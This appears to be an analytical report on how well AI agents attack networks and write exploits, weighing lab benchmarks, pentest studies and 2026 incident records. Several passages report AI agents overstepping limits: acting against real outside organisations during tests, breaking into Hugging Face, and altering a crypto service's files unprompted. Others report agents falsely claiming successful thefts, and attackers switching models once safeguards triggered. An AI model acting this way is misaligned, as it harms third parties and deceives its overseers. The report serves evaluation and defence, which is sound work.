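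Haigh interprets the results similarly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his view that they don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks without human help. These views are compatible because the second requires only that some networks are weak enough to compromise, and many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

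AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly in the next version of the range and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the success rates would show how much of the difficulty comes from getting in.

### Defended networks and real products

Other testers have added defences that AISI's earlier ranges lacked. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine with no supplied tools and let it issue one command at a time. Half of the score was for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without its source code, and half was for progress through a defended Active Directory network, from first access to full administrative control, which only Claude Mythos reached.

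Booz Allen says it scored the intrusion from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from the models' own reports. This is a good method for any network test, because an agent may report a success it didn't achieve. The same records could also show how much of each run a defender would have detected. A model that reaches the administrator's account while setting off two alerts is more dangerous than one that sets off 200 on the way there.

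Testing models without a harness makes the comparison between them cleaner, but it is harder to defend as a measure of risk because real attackers can add whatever software helps. Booz Allen itself warns that testing models in isolation understates the danger. It has since added results for newer models that replace some of its original rankings. The report also calls for faster adoption of AI in cyber defence, a field in which Booz Allen sells services.

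Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, uses real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber tests, where agents have to find previously unknown flaws and reach a stated security objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
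| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Testing on real products avoids the concern, which applied to several VAST scenarios, that a simulated service lacks the original flaw. But the difficulty labels don't predict the scores well. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Either the labels reflect what people find difficult, or each group has too few challenges for such differences to mean much. The zeros at the top show that some targets were still beyond both models.

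Irregular also tests whole attacks in CyScenarioBench, where the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On a third set of short, well-defined tasks, Astra solved 20 of 22 (91%) in at least one of several attempts. That rate isn't comparable with the 59% average, because a single success was enough to count a task as solved.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025) is the best-known comparison of agents and people on a live network. Ten professional testers looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The researchers ran six existing agents on the same network, along with their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a main agent creates helpers for particular jobs and a separate component checks their findings.

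This design has two advantages over a simulated network. Nobody had planted the flaws, so the participants had to find the weak machines among thousands of others. The human testers' results also provide a comparison for the agent's vulnerability count, which would be hard to interpret alone if nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the network contained.

ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct, which implies that two of its 11 reports were wrong. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the harness mattered a great deal, as it did in the tests of V8 exploits.

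The agents had higher false-positive rates than the professionals. For example, ARTEMIS could mistake a failed login for a successful one when the web page loaded normally afterward. Two false reports take little time to check, but a company that ran such an agent across many networks would need people to sort through its findings. An attacker would waste time on a false lead and might set off an alert while following it.

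ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Most of the professionals took over a Windows machine through a browser-based remote-control page, which ARTEMIS could not operate properly. In another case, working from the command line helped. Modern browsers would not load an old server's management page because of its outdated encryption, so people gave up on it. ARTEMIS connected anyway with a command-line tool and found a vulnerability.

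One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional tester. The comparison leaves out the work of building the harness, supervising ARTEMIS on a live network and checking its reports. The cost per valid vulnerability would also be more useful than the hourly cost for choosing between them.

The study is weaker evidence about attacks that defenders resist. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally stop, so ARTEMIS did not have to avoid detection. The study also covered only one network and ten people, a small sample of a profession in which skill varies widely. Current models would probably do better than those tested, particularly if they can use a browser more reliably.

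### SCONE-bench and smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and often control money directly. They allow an unusually direct test of whether AI results on previously exploited vulnerabilities carry over to new targets. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) introduced SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

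For each contract, the researchers copied the blockchain as it stood before the original attack and ran the copy on their own machine, so no real money moved. The agent had to write an exploit that increased its own balance by more than a small minimum. Testers can use the balance as a simple check for success and measure severity by how much money the exploit would have taken.

The researchers then tested two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on contracts with no known vulnerability. They started with more than nine million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept only tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in liquidity, which left 2,849 contracts.

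| Contracts | Number | Exploited by at least one model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited by attackers, 2020–2025 | 405 | 207 | 51% |
| Those exploited after 1 March 2025 | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| Recently deployed, no known vulnerability | 2,849 | 2 | 0.07% |

The second row was a check for memorised answers, since most of the models' training data ended before those attacks. The success rate did not fall, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the successes in the first row. The check is imperfect because it covered only 34 contracts and because the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models behind the 19 successes, ran past March.

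The drop from 56% to 0.07%, a factor of about 800, may reflect how few of the new contracts were vulnerable rather than a failure of the agents' skill to transfer. Every contract in the first two rows had a flaw that somebody had used to steal money, whereas most of the 2,849 may have had none. The agents found half of the exploitable contracts if there were only four, but 5% if there were 40. Nobody knows how many there were, so the experiment measures how often the agents find an exploit in a new contract, but not how often they succeed on a vulnerable one.

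The two flaws were real and previously unknown, so the agents' abilities transferred in at least some cases. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a value could also change the stored data, which let a caller inflate their own balance. The other contract did not check who should receive certain fees. Four days after the agents found this flaw, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

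One pass over all 2,849 contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The two exploits were worth $3,694 together, leaving a profit of only $218 before counting anyone's time. With so few successes, one more or one fewer would have changed the conclusion. Cheaper models would increase the profit, while competition from other attackers and defenders would reduce it.

Test results are relatively likely to carry over to real targets when the targets are contracts. Anyone can read a contract's state, and all 2,849 had published source code, so an agent didn't have to guess the version or configuration. An attacker can copy the blockchain, try an exploit privately as often as necessary and then use it on the real contract, which runs the same code. The exploit itself can deliver the money, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a login or reach a second machine.

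Even so, conditions can change between the test on a copy and the real attack. The money may leave the contract, the owner may pause it, or somebody watching pending transactions may copy the exploit and submit it first. These problems are much smaller than those on a company network, where an attacker can't make an exact copy of the target. A good result on contracts is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do against a mail gateway or a bank's internal systems.

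### Legal and ethical limits on live tests

Anthropic's researchers could work on copies, but a tester who wants to attack a live system needs its owner's permission. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime even if the intruder does no damage. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits much of the same conduct, although since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The owner's permission may not be enough if the system runs on another company's servers or holds other people's data.

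Nobody can therefore lawfully measure how often an agent would succeed on a random sample of the world's systems. Live tests cover systems whose owners agreed to them, and those owners may take security more seriously than most. The owners also set limits, normally through a contract that lists the machines the tester may attack and the methods allowed. The contract may exclude fragile equipment or systems the business can't operate without, even though an attacker might choose those targets.

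Target selection is similar in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The company publishes a scope, usually a list of websites or products, and often forbids flooding a service, deceiving employees or opening customers' data. Within that scope, researchers often choose the targets with the highest rewards or the newest software. Other people have already reported many of the easy flaws, and a duplicate report normally earns nothing. An agent's bounty earnings are therefore hard to convert into a success rate, since an agent that earns nothing may have found flaws that someone else reported first.

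Organisations can avoid part of the consent problem by testing their own systems. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. The UK government has also been trying frontier models in its cyber defence work, partly because synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) acknowledges.

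Permission from the target's owner doesn't protect third parties if the agent leaves the agreed target, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures that four AI developers made between July and October about unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. He says about half involved actions that reached an outside party.

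In some of these cases, the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, while the agents' instructions described an offline simulation. An agent may then attack a real company while following the rules it was given for the exercise. The tester therefore has to enforce the boundary from outside the agent, by blocking connections to anything not on the agreed list and having someone who can stop the run watch it.

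These precautions can also affect the result, because stopping an agent before a risky command leaves it unclear whether the command would have worked. The tester should record each intervention and report those runs separately, since counting them as either failures or successes would misstate what the agent could do.

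## Comparing test results with recorded attacks

Because live tests are restricted, records of real attacks are the main check on whether test scores carry over to real targets. Scores rose quickly in 2026. The best published ExploitGym result went from 17% in May to 42% in September, though the settings may have differed. AISI called progress since April "striking", according to The Straits Times. If a shortage of exploits were the main limit on attackers, recorded attacks should have risen too. Some records show a rise, but they rarely include who or what wrote the exploit.

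### Attacks on flaws found with AI

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked how often attackers exploit vulnerabilities found with AI. He combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then looked for them in VulnCheck's KEV catalogue. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation. VulnCheck saw attackers use four of the 14 against its canaries, real vulnerable machines that it monitors.

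In the same half-year, the ratio of new KEV entries to new CVEs was 1.4%, so Garrity sees no sign that AI-found vulnerabilities are more likely to be exploited than others. The comparison is rough, partly because the 95% interval for the AI-found vulnerabilities (14 of 1,061) is 0.8% to 2.2%. The 1.4% also counts all 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in that half-year, however old they were. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the report, shows that 148 of them had been public for more than a year. Without those, attackers had exploited at most 347 of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs, or about 1%. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, attackers may have used them slightly more often than other new flaws, though the difference could easily be chance.

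Garrity also followed the results of Project Glasswing, the vulnerability-finding programme that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs to them, and only one had confirmed exploitation. That is a rate of 0.8%, with an interval of 0.1% to 4.4%, so Glasswing's CVEs could be much less likely to be exploited than the average CVE, or about three times as likely. Calculating the rate from all 23,019 findings would be misleading, because attackers would have to discover the unpublished flaws for themselves.

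Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about AI's security capabilities. His figures reasonably counter the claim that AI-found flaws had already caused a wave of attacks by mid-2026. They are poor evidence of how well AI writes exploits, because they record how flaws were found, not how attackers exploited them. An exploit that a model wrote for a flaw found by a person would not add to his count of 14.

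The lists also leave out the flaws that matter most for this comparison, which are the ones attackers find with AI. They contain vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed, often after the vendor had prepared a fix. An attacker has good reason to keep a flaw secret, and wouldn't credit the model if the flaw later became public.

### What KEV records miss

The ratio of KEV entries to CVEs fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4%, partly because the number of new CVEs grew faster than the number of KEV entries. In the first half of 2026, new CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while KEV entries rose by 10%. The lower ratio doesn't mean that attacks are falling. If AI helps researchers publish thousands of minor flaws, the ratio will fall even while attacks increase.

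The number of KEV entries depends on which organisations look for exploitation and report it. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress security companies, were the first to report exploitation for 90 of the 495 vulnerabilities. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to such companies assigning more CVEs to WordPress plugins. Better recording can therefore look like an increase in attacks. Catalogues can also omit vulnerabilities that have been exploited. VulnCheck's canaries recorded exploitation of 61 of the 495, but CISA had listed only 12 of those.

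Attackers also choose targets for their value and reach, so their targets may have little in common with those in benchmarks. A third of the KEV entries were for content management systems, the software behind many websites, while ExploitBench tests only V8. A model could get much better at escaping V8's sandbox without affecting attacks on WordPress plugins, which often don't require that skill.

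Exploit counts are a poor substitute for records of attacks. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 identifiers, and attributed much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. During 2025, it added about 420 CVEs with 2025 identifiers to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Attackers were therefore known to have used at most about 4% of the CVEs with tracked exploits.

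### Newer counts from autumn 2026

Garrity's data end in June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and attackers began using ARTEX, an open-source program that connects language models to hacking tools. Later counts are higher. By late November, CISA had added about a third more vulnerabilities to its catalogue than in all of 2025, based on KBY Technologies' figures.

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and The Business Times published the results in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most firms reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. Kroll's incident count rose 72% from a year earlier, and Booz Allen's rose 27%. But ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reports that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, and that Rapid7's count rose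 41% while its number of severe cases stayed level.

The survey is fairly good evidence that attacks increased, but weak evidence that AI-written exploits caused the increase. The firms used different baselines. A victim turned away by one firm may also have called several others, so requests for help could have grown faster than breaches. In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, also became public. Researchers had found them with AI, but attacks are likely to rise after the disclosure of such widespread flaws whether people or models write the exploits.

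### What would link an exploit to AI

The best proof that a model wrote an exploit used in an attack would combine a session log in which the model writes the exploit, a record of the same code running on the victim's system, and a search that finds no earlier public version. Investigators usually have less evidence than this.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's records of an account | What the attacker asked for and what the model wrote | Whether the code worked on the victim's system |
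| The attacker's own prompts and session files | Which models and tools the attacker used, and for what | What happened in sessions stored elsewhere |
| Clues in the exploit's code | That a model may have written or edited it | How much a person contributed |
| A decoy machine's records | What the attacker's tool did to the decoy | What it achieved on other machines |
| Posts on criminal forums | That people wanted to use AI | Whether anyone succeeded |

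Strong claims about AI-assisted attacks can rest on weak evidence. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals were using a tool called HexStrike AI against Citrix products. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) describes forum posts in which people discussed doing this. But attackers had already exploited the most serious of the Citrix flaws before its disclosure, so attacks on that flaw did not prove that the tool worked.

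### The best-documented cases

The clearest report of criminals with an AI-written exploit is Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, which describes a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. According to SecurityWeek, a prominent crime group developed the exploit, a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication in an open-source administration tool. Google worked with the tool's maker to prevent mass exploitation.

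The exploit and the flaw are established, but Google inferred the use of AI. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* mentions clues in the code and says Google thinks the group probably didn't use Claude Mythos. The group planned a wide-scale attack, which Google says it may have prevented, so the case is better evidence of what criminals can obtain than of harm to victims. Getting past a login check also takes different skills from defeating V8's memory defences.

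Anthropic had more direct evidence of AI use in the espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, because the attackers were using its own model. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the company found that a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation. That percentage covers the whole operation, so it doesn't measure how much of the exploit code Claude wrote. Anthropic later said the campaign stood out for the way an agent linked the stages of the attack, not for the number of techniques.

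The attackers who targeted South Korean banks in 2026 left prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings in public folders, revealing their use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). They mainly used a DeepSeek model, along with Claude Code and Grok. They also stole data on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI notice described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). But an attack run by AI doesn't necessarily involve an AI-written exploit. UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* reports that many ARTEX attacks relied on weak or known passwords and missing multi-factor authentication.

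Check Point found broader evidence in ten ARTEX installations whose databases were open to anyone. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes agents exploiting flaws that let them run code on other people's machines. One agent found cloud storage credentials through an unprotected interface and used them to alter files that a cryptocurrency service distributed to its users. Nobody had told it to attack the service this way. These records show that agents can exploit live systems with little supervision, although many of the flaws were basic, such as missing authentication.

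Agents' claims of success are less reliable. In one campaign, some ARTEX agents reported stealing cryptocurrency because a service had returned the word "success", but the attacker's wallet was empty. An investigator who relied on the agents' logs would have counted thefts that never happened. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon, which recorded suspected ARTEX activity on its decoys, had moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX and could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere.

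The ARTEX cases are also weak evidence of what the highest-scoring models could do for an attacker. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the ten installations. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 triggered, the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. The top scores on ExploitGym come from stronger models with their safeguards off, which most attackers can't get.

OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so AI's role is not in doubt. The break-in is therefore some of the best evidence that agents can get into a live system, but no criminal chose the target, and the agents had resources that an ordinary attacker might lack.

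Much less public evidence is available about the attacks on governments in autumn 2026. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November, and BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that it affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. The breach is established, but the government said only that the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools, in a statement quoted by Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026).

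The British prime minister was more definite, saying that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department. The European Commission also described an attack it detected on 22 October as AI-assisted. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports all three cases, but none of the statements it describes identifies an exploit that AI wrote. Canada said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were already well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster.

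### From a test score to a number of attacks

A chain of estimates can show how a high test score might lead to few attacks or many. Each step counts only the cases left after the previous one. The following example uses invented numbers. There are 100 newly disclosed flaws, each in a product used by 1,000 companies, which makes 100,000 possible targets. An agent scores 50% in a test on these flaws. In the first scenario, attempts are expensive and attackers choose their targets carefully. In the second, attempts are cheap and attackers use agents against almost every target.

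| Step | Expensive attempts | Cheap mass attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The agent can exploit the flaw in a test (50%) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The exploit works on the deployed version (40%) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| The attacker can reach the system (25%) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The attacker bothers to try (1% or 80%) | 50 | 4,000 |
| Nobody stops the attempt (50% or 20%) | 25 | 800 |

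When attempts are expensive, a score of 50% leads to 25 break-ins, or one for every 4,000 possible targets. A perfect score would only double that to 50. Cheap attempts raise the total to 800 at the same 50% score, even though defenders stop a larger share of them. Real defenders might well stop a larger share too, since the FBI notes that ARTEX creates noisy traffic that can trigger alerts, but it also warns that the tool's speed leaves little time to respond.

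A KEV catalogue might not show this change at all, because it counts flaws instead of victims. If the attackers in the first scenario tried each of the 50 exploitable flaws once, a catalogue that recorded every attempt would list 50 flaws in both scenarios, even though the number of break-ins rose 32-fold. Incident counts would be more likely to show the increase.

The steps may also depend on each other. A company that leaves an old machine exposed to the internet may also be slow to install patches and have nobody watching for intruders. Multiplying percentages averaged over all companies would then underestimate the number of break-ins. A tester should estimate each step only for the systems that remain after the previous step, as the example assumes.

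Some recent campaigns give a rough idea of how often real attempts succeed. The figures in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) imply the following rates.

| Campaign using ARTEX | Targets tried | Known compromises | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT company | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Espionage group Vapor Panda | More than 200 | At least 9 | About 4% |

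The 2,250 figure counts attempted sign-ins, according to IBTimes UK, although some reports describe it as the number of customers whose systems the attackers could access. Neither percentage is a success rate for exploits. The ConnectWise attackers, for example, started with stolen application identities that the customers' systems already trusted. Investigators may also have missed some compromises. Still, by these figures, a campaign can fail against more than nine targets in ten and produce over a hundred victims.

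Breaking in doesn't guarantee a profit either. In the cryptocurrency campaign, Check Point found 292 objectives and 230 reported security findings, but the attacker made no money. Another operator's agents stole more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, but only three were usable. Check Point put the cost of the models at $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports a third campaign, in which agents took more than 190,000 sets of login details for a mobile game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, and at that rate the attacker would have had some 6,000 usable accounts after about five days.

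## Why estimates of time to exploit differ

If AI is making attackers faster, the time they take to exploit a vulnerability should be falling. Estimates of this time published in 2026 include one hour, five days, 80 days and minus seven days. All four may be correct, because they cover different intervals and different sets of vulnerabilities.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Time to exploit is the interval from a starting event to an end event, and there is no standard choice of either. The clock can start at any of these points:

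| Start | What an attacker has by then | Problem with the date |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour of the flaw gets out | A rough idea of what is wrong | Usually nobody records it |
| Developers put the fix in the public source code | The exact change | An attacker may not notice that the change concerns security |
| The fixed version ships | The old and new versions, to compare | Many users install it much later |
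| The CVE appears | A description of the flaw | It can come before or after the fix |

It can stop at any of these:

| End | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A crash | Somebody can trigger the flaw |
| A working exploit | Somebody can gain something from the flaw, perhaps only in a laboratory |
| A public exploit | Somebody has posted code, which may not work |
| The first recorded attack | A defender has noticed an attempt, which may not have been the first |
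| A catalogue entry | An organisation such as CISA has accepted the evidence |

The end points don't always occur in this order, and some never occur. For instance, VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

Suppose developers publish a fix on day 0, and an agent turns it into a working exploit an hour later. The fixed version and the CVE come out on day 18, and somebody records the first attack on day 98.

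| Interval | Time to exploit |
|---|---|
| Fix published to working exploit | 1 hour |
| Fixed version shipped to working exploit | −18 days |
| CVE published to first recorded attack | 80 days |
| Fix published to first recorded attack | 98 days |

The 80 days and the one hour describe the same flaw, so they don't show that exploitation has become 1,920 times faster. The negative figure is the worrying one for a user who waits for the official update, because the exploit existed for 18 days before there was an update to install. The 80 days are closer to what an administrator needs when deciding which patches can wait. The attacker on day 98 may have written a different exploit, in which case the agent's speed had nothing to do with the attack.

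### A flaw found from a rumour

The earliest starting point is in a case from August 2026, where the time is counted from when developers shared a security patch for discussion, before its release. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor and core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Within about ten minutes of the patch being shared, a website was receiving requests for files outside the permitted folder. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. He would normally expect the discussion to take a few days, with a release within a week or two.

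*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's report that his own AI agents could find the exploit when he told them only roughly what the problem was. He could therefore have used it well before the public patch, which would make the time to exploit negative if measured from the patch.

The ten minutes are the time from a shared patch to a probe, not to a successful attack. Websites also receive such probes constantly, so the timing could be a coincidence unless probes were rare on that site or this one closely matched the new flaw. Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is better evidence that a hint can be enough. But he is an expert on the software and already knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an attacker following rumours would spend some time on false ones.

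### Anthropic's experiments with patches

The one-hour figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested the company's models on 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's Firefox. For each patch, the agent received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the developers' test from the patch, so the agent had to work out how to trigger the flaw. The agent had no internet access.

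Each model made three attempts per patch, with up to three million tokens per attempt. A crash counted if it happened on the vulnerable build but not on the fixed one. The models then received their own crashing inputs and three more attempts to build an exploit, which had to read a random secret from a file outside the JavaScript sandbox.

A harder test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which no source code is available. The agent got the old and new compiled files, a reconstruction of the old code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's public advisory. It attacked a live copy of Windows Server 2025 from an ordinary account. Full success meant gaining SYSTEM privileges, which give control of the machine.

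| Model | Firefox crashes, of 18 | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes, of 21 | Windows takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. The 18 Windows crashes took under six hours and cost about $2,200, while the eight takeovers cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reports that the takeovers took 18 hours.

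These times are close to the best the model could do. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues used the fastest successful attempt out of three. For Firefox exploits, they added the time of the fastest crash to the time of the fastest exploit attempt, so the total combines two separate runs. If single attempts took three hours on average and varied a lot, the fastest of three might take about one hour. An attacker can get the same speed by running three agents at once, but has to pay for all of them.

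The 12-hour figure also seems to be the time for the slowest of the eight exploits, because the researchers sorted the flaws by time rather than adding the times together. An attacker working on the flaws one at a time would need longer. For Windows, the timing excludes about two hours of file preparation.

Xiao and colleagues used fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, and measured the one hour from when the agent received its task. To have an exploit within an hour of a fix's release, an attacker would have to notice the fix at once, recognise that it concerned security and have the harness ready. The figure also excludes the time spent building the harness, which came from Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla.

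But users did have to wait for the fixed version, which Mozilla released 18 days after publishing the patch for the first flaw that Mythos Preview exploited. The median wait for the 18 patches was 19 days. The wait is probably shorter now because Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

Xiao and colleagues tested how repeatable the crashes were by running three models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 runs on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%, so Mythos Preview can crash Firefox through those seven flaws almost every time. The researchers didn't repeat the exploit stage in the same way, so the one-hour exploit could be typical or lucky.

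They conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. Their own results are weaker. Mythos Preview built exploits for fewer than half of the flaws in each set, the Firefox exploits took 12 hours, and the Windows exploits cost $15,700. The claim fits the crashes better than it fits the working exploits.

A similar problem affects their comparison with Microsoft's ratings. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. But a crash doesn't contradict a prediction that exploitation is unlikely. The better evidence against the ratings is that the model took over the machine through one flaw in the lowest category.

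Press reports made the end point even less clear. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* described the 18 Windows crashes as 18 exploits, "the first in 31 minutes". It also gave a cost of less than $2,000 per exploit, a figure that applies to the eight takeovers. A reader could easily conclude that Mythos Preview takes over Windows in half an hour.

### Epoch AI's experiment with unshipped fixes

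In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a real attack (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. GLM 5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at some exploit work. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete V8 exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

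Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the fixed version ships, and describes them as ordinary improvements. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the model received the current Firefox version, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes not yet in the stable version, and it then had to recognise the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and build the attack without further help.

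The attack was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM 5.3 built such a page for all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours of the 48 allowed. Each version was current for a little under a week on average, so an attacker who started on release day would typically have had five or six days left before the next version.

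Epoch AI's six out of six can't be compared with Anthropic's eight out of 18, because Epoch AI's model needed only one route into each version and could pick the easiest. If a version had ten unshipped fixes and the model had an independent 44% chance with each, it would succeed with at least one 99.7% of the time.

The six successes were also not fully independent, because one flaw contributed to several of them. On the most recent versions, the unshipped fixes alone were not enough. The model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt, so part of the result is a zero-day attack. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues think the fix will make similar attacks harder, so the earlier success rate may not hold for later versions.

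Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. Spread over six versions, that comes to at least $16,700 per version. A real attacker could skip some work needed only for the experiment, but would probably still pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

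The same approach failed on Chrome after about another $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might work. No provider's safeguards stopped the Firefox attacks, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

### Why VulnCheck's median fell

Estimates based on attack records are much longer. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's median time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The full distribution shows a smaller speedup than the median does.

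| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

The first two rows add up to 38% of flaws in 2025 and 39% in early 2026, so the share with evidence of exploitation within a month of publication barely changed. The share of flaws more than two years old changed most, falling from 26% to 19%. With fewer old flaws in the list, the median flaw is younger, even if attackers turn new flaws into exploits no faster than before.

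The share exploited on or before publication has no clear trend. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024, and the share then rose to 29% before falling to 23%. The share also depends on how quickly organisations publish CVEs. If an organisation publishes a CVE two days earlier, an attack that would have come before publication may come after it.

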